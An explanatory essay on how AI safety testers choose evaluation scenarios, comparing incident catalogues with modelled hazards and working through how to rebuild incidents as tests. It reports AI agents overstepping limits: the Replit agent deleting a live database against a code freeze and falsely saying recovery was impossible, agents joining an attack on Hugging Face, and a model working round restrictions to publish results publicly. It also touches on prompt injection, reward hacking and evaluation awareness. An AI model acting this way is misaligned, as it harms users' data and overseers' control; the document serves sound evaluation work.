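# Choosing AI evaluation scenarios: observed incidents and modelled hazards

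## What evaluation scenarios are and where they come from

People who test AI systems for safety must choose which situations to test, because they cannot test every one a system will meet. A team might have 1,000 test runs to use before it releases a new coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's behalf. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities. The team could use its runs to recreate that situation and a few dozen like it, and check that the new agent does better. Or it could use them to test for a harm nobody has recorded, such as an agent helping a power company employee break into the company's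 control systems.

An evaluation scenario is a specified situation in which testers run an AI system and score its behaviour. The specification covers the task, the tools, the surroundings and any other parties, such as a distressed user or an attacker. Researchers use the term loosely. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) applies it to a user's mindset as well as to a real-world situation, and reserves "probe" for a scenario with criteria for passing. An evaluation suite is a set of scenarios whose results people interpret together. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a suite exists to help with a specific decision about risk, such as whether to release a model, and that its designers should identify that decision before writing any tests.

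### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone intervened or by chance. A hazard is a condition or capability that could lead to harm, whether or not it already has.

Official definitions are similar to these. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) define incidents as events that lead to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They classify near misses as hazards. However, the AI Incident Database, a prominent public collection of failures, includes cases in which a system nearly caused harm, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). The same event can therefore be an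 incident in one catalogue and a hazard in another, so totals from the two are not comparable.

In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues code this as a demonstrated capability and the Replit deletion as realised harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer from the Copilot flaw. The distinction matters to test designers because both cases can inspire a test, but only the Replit case is evidence that the failure happens in ordinary work.

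Neither case shows how often. For that a tester needs the exposure: the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, in conversations, agent runs or hours. Ten deleted databases in a thousand agent runs would be alarming, and ten in a hundred million might not be. Public catalogues have no such denominator, and their percentages are easy to misread. In the registry, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted involved real harm, or 24%. That figure reflects who publishes. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations supply 242 of the 336 records, and only 3 of the 242 had a real victim. (The registry's compilers work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they declare.)

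Even a good rate from last year predicts next year only if the process behind it is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. AI in use seldom meets that condition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuous improvement of the models can suddenly shift the probabilities of the associated risks.

### Three sources of scenarios

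Testers can start from past failures. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot or similar application had misbehaved and the exchange, or much of it, was public. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay said the Holocaust was made up when asked about it. The team then wrote a corrected version of each conversation, bringing the set to 136, and used the set to check whether moderation filters would have caught the failures. A tester could also create an incident-derived scenario by putting the same user messages to a new chatbot and scoring its replies.

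Scenarios can also come from records of ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Unlike a collection of incidents, recorded-use replay draws on conversations that were not chosen because something went wrong.

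Few outsiders have logs on that scale, and in sectors with sensitive data there may be no logs to share. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) suggests instead collecting descriptions of real use cases, expanding them into testable scenarios and having people verify the result. These scenarios are based on real use, but they are not a sample of it, so they cannot be used to estimate how often something happens.

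Finally, testers can reason forward from a hazard, whether or not it has ever led to an incident. Gekker and colleagues work through an example close to the power-company case. A decision maker who must allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues narrow the worry to developers employed by the infrastructure operator. These developers already know how to program and roughly how the site works, so help with either would add little, but they lack the skill to move from one machine to the next inside the network while still able to run malicious code. The test therefore targets that skill, and the danger threshold is moving between machines in a way that standard security products would probably miss.

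### How often, and whether at all

Developers can use a suite of scenarios to estimate how often a failure will occur in use, or to find out whether a rare and severe failure is possible at all. They often conflate the two purposes. Williams and colleagues describe the usual pre-release evaluation as a mix of prompts that testers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial, and used for both purposes. They consider such prompts crucial for stress-testing but a poor guide to how often failures will occur.

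Estimating how often a failure occurs takes a great many scenarios that resemble real use. After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured a form of reward hacking (gaming the training objective instead of doing the task) in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. A team that drew 1,000 random conversations would have had a 70% chance of seeing no cases. Finding no cases in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.3%. If a failure occurs 3 times in 100,000, about the lowest rate the OpenAI team tried to detect, a tester needs about 100,000 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

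Results from hand-picked prompts can sometimes yield a rough rate if the tester knows how common each kind of request is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024. The model refused similar shares of benchmark prompts in two categories, 84.8% for violence and extremism and 80.6% for sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the prevalence of these categories was 0.79% and 5.93%. Multiplying each prevalence by the share of prompts the model did not refuse gives calibrated frequencies of about 0.12% and 1.15%, nearly a tenfold difference. These values come from the paper's appendix. The multiplication shows that the main text attaches the refusal rates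 and results to the wrong categories. The correction assumes that benchmark prompts are as hard to refuse as real requests in the same category, which is doubtful for prompts written to be hard.

By contrast, a tester who wants to know whether a failure is possible needs to produce it only once, and so has good reason to choose the conditions most likely to cause it, supply good tools and try many times. Supervisors who stress-test banks reason in a similar way. But even a thousand failed attempts do not prove that a better attacker would fail too, and a high success rate does not measure how likely the harm is. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and provide little information about how likely or consequential its use would be.

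For both uses, Yu and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the failure rate on the benchmark by the prevalence of the situation in the world and the severity of the outcome. A company could in principle measure all three for deleted databases from its own records, but no records exist for estimating the prevalence of the attack on the power company, and its severity is an educated guess. Testing can inform only the failure rate. Even if the attack's prevalence were very low, the scenario would not be negligible if the outcome were severe enough.

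### What 210 published benchmarks cover

The same paper is now the fullest survey of how safety tests are built, covering 210 AI safety benchmarks (published, reusable test sets). Yu and colleagues searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, and a preprint server, for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related word in the title or abstract. They read the abstracts, dropped papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark in English, and coded the rest in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to confirm this.

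Among other things, they coded the kind of risk each benchmark addresses, using the Rumsfeld matrix, named after the US defence secretary who popularised the phrase "unknown unknowns". The matrix classifies risks by awareness (whether people are conscious of the risk) and understanding (whether they have empirical knowledge of how it comes about).

| Category | Awareness and understanding | Typical test | Benchmarks |
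|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Aware, understood | Fixed prompts for a risk named in advance, such as toxic text or familiar jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Aware, not understood | Automated search for new versions of an expected failure, such as new jailbreaks | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Not aware, understood | A problem familiar from other research but seldom treated as a safety risk, such as errors on data unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
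| Unknown unknowns | Not aware, not understood | Open-ended exploration that turns up behaviour nobody foresaw, such as herding among several agents | 2 (1%) |

The benchmarks in the first row can test for risks that have never caused an accident. The appendix describes known knowns as hazards with empirical verification, but in practice the coding picks out predefined risks with predetermined triggers, which need no incident behind them. For example, Le Jeune and colleagues report that AIR-Bench's developers took 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and generated about 6,000 prompts to match. Writing these prompts did not require a recorded incident. The review does not sort benchmarks by whether their scenarios came from incidents, logs or a model of harm, so its counts cannot show which source is most common.

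The counts also deserve some caution. One author coded each benchmark and another cross-checked it, after a trial round in which two coders compared labels on 10 items and discussed their differences. The paper calls the exact counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements". Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sound way to collect the kinds of practice in a field, but it does not make the sample representative, so the 81% figure applies only to these 210 benchmarks. The search did not cover private test suites inside AI companies. The smallest category is also unstable, because once a study has found an unforeseen behaviour, the next benchmark for it counts as a test of a known risk.

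However, the imbalance of 170 to 2 would still be large even if a good deal of the coding were wrong, and other figures in the review support the same conclusion. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data and 143 test isolated single exchanges. Pass-or-fail proportions are the main or only measure in 166, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. A pass rate on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence about how often failures occur, because nobody drew the prompts from real use. It is also weak evidence about unforeseen severe failures, because somebody had to think of each risk before testing for it.

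### Three positions on the choice

Some argue that tests should start from real cases. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Sean McGregor took aviation as his model when he started the AI Incident Database so that developers could learn from past mistakes. Le Jeune and colleagues call tests derived from regulations and theory "speculative approaches" that may miss the failures that actually happen. Others, including Gekker and colleagues, who worked at the security firm Pattern Labs, think it is best to design evaluations only after modelling the threat. The strongest reason for that order comes from research on catastrophic risk, which Jackson and colleagues describe as dealing with low-probability, high-impact harms that have little empirical precedent. A team that waits for a record of the worst harms will start testing too late. A third group wants to combine the sources.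 *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a proposal for testing defences against deception, recommends reported incidents for realism, role-played attacks for control and machine-generated scenarios for coverage. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) already combines automatically generated scenarios, exploratory probing by an auditing tool, and hand-written cases that draw on documented incidents and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

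Advocates of observed incidents and advocates of modelled hazards disagree less than their wording suggests. Le Jeune and colleagues present their collection as a complement to theoretical frameworks, and Williams and colleagues keep stress tests alongside replay. The two sides still disagree about the proportions, and those who favour combining the approaches have no formula for setting them. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, favour combining experimental results, historical data and expert judgment, but list how to do so in a principled way as an open problem.

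## Turning observed failures into tests

An incident report describes what went wrong on one occasion. A test needs a situation that a different model can enter, and a way to tell whether that model failed. A team can get from the report to the test in seven steps:

1. Collect cases from several kinds of source.
2. Check how each source selects its cases.
3. Separate each failure into its trigger, the tools the system had, the missing safeguard and the outcome.
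4. Rebuild the setting where nothing real can break.
5. Vary the parts.
6. Confirm that the original failure recurs in the rebuilt setting.
7. Hold some variants back from the developers.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, carried out most of these steps for 96 reported failures of AI agents, including the Replit deletion. Their results give some idea of how often a rebuilt failure recurs and what can go wrong when rebuilding one.

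### Collecting cases

The AI Incident Database is one of three collections that researchers commonly cite, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Its editors attach news stories, court filings and company disclosures to a record of each event. Atherton and McGregor (2026) instruct the editors, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, to record what a source alleges without judging whether it is true.

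The database also has a category for "issues", meaning alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports without a qualifying event were piling up in the review queue. At least nine of these reports concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but the editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. An issue is thus a hazard that testers can use as a starting point for a modelled scenario.

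The same paper introduced "variants": further incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. A single chatbot can produce thousands of near-identical failures, and editors do not have time to investigate each one. Testers can compare recorded variants to see which details changed while the outcome stayed the same. (In a test suite the word has another meaning: a version of a scenario in which the tester has deliberately changed something.)

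The database's editors count a near miss when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. They usually do not count one when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Testers will therefore find few records of safeguards that worked.

The OECD's monitor uses language models for work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write a title, a summary and other details from three articles. The monitor adds articles for up to four days after an event, and the OECD does not independently verify them. This process is fast and covers many events, but the details it produces are unreliable. The explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI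 Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", but the user, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July saying that the rollback had worked. The error may have occurred because the OECD record has the same date and the monitor writes its summary when it adds an event. Hand editing does not fully prevent the problem, since the incident's title on the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also ends with "Loss of Production Data".

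Company logs contain failures that nobody reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it, find those in which the user's mood worsened, and judge whether the chatbot had done something wrong. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. One case resembles the Replit deletion on a smaller scale. A user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without a confirmation step or a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. The method can find failures that no tester thought of, but it misses those that don't affect what the user writes.

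Logs also reveal hazards that have not yet caused harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), whose title refers to the public list of known software vulnerabilities, describes a team that had switched off approvals for its coding agents because the confirmations interrupted work. Two of the agents deleted tables in production systems. Both were scratch tables that a developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost and the company recorded no security incident. With the same access, the agents could have destroyed real data on another task. The account is anonymised and does not address how common such setups are, but a public database would be very unlikely to have recorded this hazard.

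In vulnerability disclosures, researchers show that someone could attack a product. Disclosures tend to explain the mechanism in detail, so they are easy to rebuild, but they are a poor guide to the harm that has happened so far. Wang and colleagues found 199 agent incidents suitable for rebuilding. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products in use, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in the wild, but only 2 of those were prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker. This does not make prompt injection unimportant, since vendors often fix a disclosed flaw before criminals use it, and a victim may never notice stolen data.

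Only 10 of the 199 incidents came from threat-intelligence reports, in which companies describe real attackers' campaigns. These reports are still the natural source for misuse scenarios because they show what attackers wanted and how they pursued it. But a company can describe only the campaigns it detected. A campaign also counts as one incident in a catalogue such as the Agent Incident Registry, however many victims it had.

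### Checking how a source selects its cases

The Agent Incident Registry shows how much the route to publication matters. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source up to early September 2026 and found 602 candidate records. After merging 115 duplicates, they classified the remaining 487 by how each became public.

| How the case became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
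| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Of the catalogue's 487 records, 184 (38%) involved realised harm. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations next month, the figure would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer. A single prolific publisher can also lower the share. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, removing the website that supplied the most records raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sites raises it to 40%.

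Comparisons within the catalogue can mislead in the same way. Realised harm occurs in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on assistants. Autonomy may not explain this difference, because 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems came from attacks in the wild or safety failures, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate an effect of autonomy. They also decline to estimate failure rates, because the exposure is unknown and companies seldom report when a safeguard worked.

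Atherton and McGregor expect general databases to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the database's founding paper, observed that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. Researchers also add their own selection rules. Le Jeune and colleagues, for instance, considered only failures that could harm the company deploying the chatbot, so a harm that fell entirely on the user might not qualify. Testers should note who published each case and why.

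A biased catalogue can still show what a test suite leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that combines 17 agent tools with 62 attacks. Every case puts an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns. The registry distinguishes 12 attack surfaces, or parts of a system that an incident can involve. InjecAgent's cases match three of them, with 434 resembling enterprise assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None resembles the other nine, which include memory stores and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent also has no cases without an attacker, whereas the registry has 92 such failures, including the Replit deletion.

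The audit covers one benchmark, and its mapping takes some judgment because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic setup. InjecAgent was also designed to test prompt injection, so the gap is a problem only for a company that treats a good score as evidence of general safety. Such a company would have reason to worry, because when Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents, each of five current models caused harm more often without an attacker than when the cause was an untrusted instruction. The models caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs without an attacker, compared with 0% to 28% of runs with an untrusted instruction.

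### Adding expert guidance

When a catalogue has few relevant cases, testers can also draw on the knowledge of people who work in the field. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, began with five guidelines on AI and children from the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations. She then searched the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, for words such as "child" and "teens". The search returned about 250 incidents, of which 90 were relevant. Most of these 90 fell into categories the guidelines already covered, which Kong attributes to reported cases being extreme. The final list had six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

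The next stage relied more on the incidents. Kong chose education, which earlier tests had neglected, and found 13 incidents in which a person had interacted with an AI system. She gave the title and description of each to a small language model, Mistral-7B, and told it to write five harmful prompts the user might have sent. This produced 65 unsafe prompts, and she added 65 safe ones. She then ran three versions of Llama Guard, a family of Meta models that label messages as safe or unsafe. They caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe prompts.

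The study is good evidence that the method can produce tests quickly, but weak evidence of how well Llama Guard protects children. The 65 prompts come from only 13 cases, and 37 of the prompts concern cheating. A model wrote them under an instruction to show harmful intent, so students may never have typed anything similar. The low score may also reflect a disagreement about what counts as unsafe. All three models let through a prompt asking for the answers to science questions before an exam, which a filter trained to catch dangerous content might reasonably allow. Kong acknowledges that vague definitions of unsafe content are still a key problem and wants educators involved throughout.

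### Separating the parts of a failure

Kong's prompts show how little information a title and description contain, and the AI Incident Database aims for descriptions of only about 500 characters. To rebuild an agent's failure, a tester needs to know what triggered it, which tools the agent had, which safeguard was missing and what the outcome was. Catalogues often lack these facts. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources contain no information on whether any control worked, and the field for the agent's tool access is unknown in every record.

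The tester therefore has to check the original sources, and will often find that the record is wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. They could not confirm another 7, and the remaining 2 conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

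The Replit case is well documented, and its parts still take some work to establish.

Accounts of what triggered the deletion conflict. Fortune reported the agent's explanation that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The agent generated that explanation after the event, and it also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore his data. Wang and colleagues focus on a database that development work shared with the live site, and in their account an ordinary test run set off the deletion. The test should include both triggers.

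Replit's agent had tools that let it run commands on the live database from a development session. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze in his conversation with the agent, but nothing in the software stopped the agent from ignoring it. He complained afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. In response, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, which suggests that Replit's safeguards had been missing or inadequate in these areas too.

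The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, which Lemkin later recovered. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that rollback covered database changes. The agent's false statement about recovery was a separate failure. At another company, it might have done more damage than the deletion by persuading the user to give up on recovering the data.

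### Rebuilding the setting and varying it

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect. The report says that an agent with a certain task, in a surrounding that contained a hazard, took an action that led to harm. To test the claim, they build the setting twice, once with the hazard and once without it, and run the same model in both. The effect of the hazard on that model is

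effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

The Replit scenario runs offline with invented data. The agent's instructions include a code freeze, and a user asks it to repair the search function in a demonstration app. Testing and production share a database, which is disclosed in the project notes, and the test setup recreates one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes the live records. The matched control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

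Some incidents can be only partly recreated in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other in a cybersecurity evaluation began coordinating on a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The break-out depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, which an offline test cannot reproduce. Wang and colleagues recreated the earlier point at which agents decided whether to use the board. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of 35 agents that could not finish their task posted requests for help on it, compared with none of 70 when the file listed a read-only service instead.

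A single rebuilt scenario shows how a model handles one set of circumstances. A tester who wants to know which circumstances matter can turn the case into a family of scenarios. For the Replit deletion, four factors at three levels each would be a reasonable start:

| Factor | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Running the tests rebuilds a table | A query unexpectedly returns nothing | The requested feature seems to need a changed table |
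| Database within reach | Temporary copy only | Live database, as the project notes state | Live database, visible only in a configuration file |
| Safeguard | None | Warning that names the live database | User must approve destructive commands |
| Recovery | Working rollback | Backup from the day before | Backups that the agent's credentials can also delete |

Every scenario includes the user's instruction to change nothing in production. Four factors with three levels each give 81 scenarios, and running each 20 times gives 1,620 runs. The 27 scenarios with a temporary copy serve as controls because the agent cannot damage live data in them.

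Varying whether the warning about the shared database is in plain view or in a configuration file helps to distinguish an agent that knew of the danger from one that overlooked it. Wang and colleagues found that all five models caused less harm after a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 2%. With an equally long note on another subject, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Such a warning helps only if somebody already knows about the hazard. When a user had to confirm actions, the models caused no harm. The worst level of recovery is based on a later case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a practitioner's report that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, and that the backups could not be recovered because the same credentials gave access to them.

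The tester should score the final state of the database. A scorer that searched for deletion commands would have flagged the two harmless scratch tables, and might miss data deleted another way. The tester should also record attempted deletions, since an approval step can hide an agent's willingness to delete data. A separate score should cover whether the agent tells the user the truth about the damage and the chances of recovery.

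Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a single scenario's failure rate. If none of them fails, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The design is better suited to comparing scenarios. Excluding the controls, each level of the safeguard factor covers 18 scenarios and 360 runs, which is enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% if the runs are roughly independent. The average over the family does not estimate how often real agents delete databases, because the tester chose the mix of circumstances.

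A team with only 1,000 runs could not run the full design, but it could choose 27 of the 81 scenarios so that every combination of levels of any three factors appears exactly once. At 20 runs each, these scenarios would take 540 runs and leave 460 for scenarios from other sources. The team would be less able to tell which pairs of factors act together. Short tasks can be cheap to run. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running all their replications on a new model at between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. Agents that work for hours would cost far more.

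Details such as the company, the type of data and the programming language should vary between scenarios, even though keeping them makes a test look faithful to the incident. An agent that protects a table of executives at a software company may still wipe a table of appointments at a clinic, and a team that tested only the first case would not find out.

### Confirming that the failure recurs

If a new model passes every scenario, it may be safer than the model in the incident, but the rebuilt setting may also lack something that caused the failure, or the cause given in the original report may be wrong. To rule out a broken test, Wang and colleagues first ran a scripted agent that behaves recklessly. It had to cause the harm when the hazard was present and none in the control. They also ran an actual model instructed to be reckless.

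Next the tester needs a model that fails without any such instruction, preferably the one from the incident or one of similar age. Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications (some incidents had more than one), but this took a good deal of extra effort. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused the reported harm in 57 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the remaining 51 without any change to the scenario. Another 16 succeeded after repairs, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing product detail. The other 12 never reproduced the harm.

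The 23 cases are especially useful to testers because they suggest that the scenario works and that current models have stopped making the mistake. If Wang and colleagues had tested only current models, they could not have told these cases apart from broken tests. But a weaker model may fail for a different reason than the original model did, so its failure does not establish what happened in the incident.

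The outcome for any one incident also depends on who rebuilds it. A different AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing versions. The overall rate of harm was similar, at 11 of 30 runs in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same outcome, recurring or not, in both versions. An average over many rebuilt incidents is therefore more reliable than the result for a single one, and for an important case it makes sense to have two teams build the scenario separately.

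The model under test may also have read about a famous incident. The Replit deletion has been in the news and in research papers since July 2025. The reference list of *SNARE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that overstep their task, gives the exact number of executive records, 1,206. Wang and colleagues' scenario has the same number of records in its table of executives. A model that recognised the story might be more careful than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Recognising the story could also make the model more likely to realise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently as a result. A tester can check by running the same scenario with the famous details and with new ones. If the model does better with the famous details, only the version with new details is worth counting.

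### Holding variants back

Developers use failed tests to improve a model. Once they have trained the model on a scenario, or adjusted a safeguard until the test passes, a good score on that scenario no longer shows that the underlying failure is fixed. Some variants of the scenario therefore have to be kept from developers.

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Its developers drafted 300 scenarios, partly from postmortems of real incidents, and assigned 204 to development and 96 to testing. They say they did not tune their settings on the 96. They also built a separate suite of 630 scenarios independently of the system's rules. This is good practice, but they publish which scenarios belong to which group, so the division holds only if later users respect it. Wang and colleagues have likewise released their code, replications and session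 logs. Others can therefore check the work, but the material may also end up in future models' training data, deliberately or by accident.

It also matters which variants the testers withhold. If they withhold a third of the Replit scenarios at random, almost every one will have a very similar counterpart in the developers' set. They would learn more by withholding all 27 scenarios with one of the triggers, such as the query that returns nothing, along with some unfamiliar settings. If a fix then cuts the failure rate from 30% to 3% on the 54 scenarios the developers have seen, but only to 20% on the other 27, the developers have mostly taught the agent to handle the two triggers they saw.

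A new model's score can be hard to interpret even if the model wasn't trained on the test. Wang and colleagues ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same 63 replications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may well be safer, but it had also built the replications, and the comparison leaves out another 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

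### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's use of incident-derived tests. It concerns an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. Existing tests had given OpenAI no reason to keep the model from limited internal use, but once in use it behaved in ways those tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. It once published results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only internally. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable, and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence.

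OpenAI paused access and used the observed failures to write new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, gave users more control, and added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout and can interrupt it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the internal settings in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

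The account is strong evidence that a developer's tests can miss failures that appear soon after people start using a model. The company could see the new failures in its own records, so no test designer had to imagine them. Few outside organisations could have found them this way.

OpenAI also claims that improving on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but it publishes no figures to support this. It does not say how many settings it replayed, how many unwanted actions occurred with the old and the new safeguards, or how much work the model did after its return. The training, the monitor and the user controls all changed in the same period, so any of them could have caused the improvement. OpenAI notes that a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. Part of any improvement could therefore be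 luck, unless OpenAI also repeated the runs with the old safeguards. It mentions no cases held back while it built the safeguards. It chose the replayed settings because the model had misbehaved in them, so they are suitable for checking a repair but a poor basis for forecasting how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. To support its claim, OpenAI would need to publish failure rates from repeated runs, with and without the new safeguards, on incidents it had not used in the repair.

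## Judging whether past failures still predict future ones

A scenario rebuilt from an incident can show whether a developer has fixed a known fault. To use past failures to predict future ones, a tester must also assume that the process behind them is stationary, or changes in a way the tester can correct for. AI failures are not stationary, because the chance of failure in a given situation changes, for instance when a developer replaces the model, and because people put AI systems to new uses, which changes the situations. Incident catalogues mix both changes with shifts in what journalists and researchers report.

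### What an incident count contains

The number of reported incidents in a period is the product of three factors:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance of being reported

The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as one agent task. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts conflate the failure rate with the amount of exposure and the share of failures that get reported. The invented figures below show three ways reports about a coding agent could double in a year.

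| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Chance of being reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 0.02% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, safer agent with more use | 40 million | 0.01% | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Second year, more press attention | 10 million | 0.02% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, less safe agent | 10 million | 0.04% | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

The safer agent's failure rate is half as high, but its exposure is four times as great, so reports double. The public is still worse off, with 4,000 failures instead of 2,000. A regulator may care most about that total, but a tester who wants to know how an agent will behave on its next task needs the failure rate.

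Outsiders can seldom measure all three factors. Mengesha and colleagues therefore compare trends between two periods, because a reporting bias that stays the same cancels out:

change in failure rate = change in reports ÷ change in exposure

For the safer agent this gives 2 ÷ 4, a halving, and the tester does not need to know that the press reported only 5% of failures. But small errors in the inputs add up. Suppose a team knows the harm and the exposure in each of the two years to within a factor of 1.5, at 95% confidence, and the four errors are independent. The team then knows the change in the failure rate only to within a factor of 2.25, so an apparent halving could be anything from a 78% fall to a 13% rise.

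### The AI Incident Database's yearly counts

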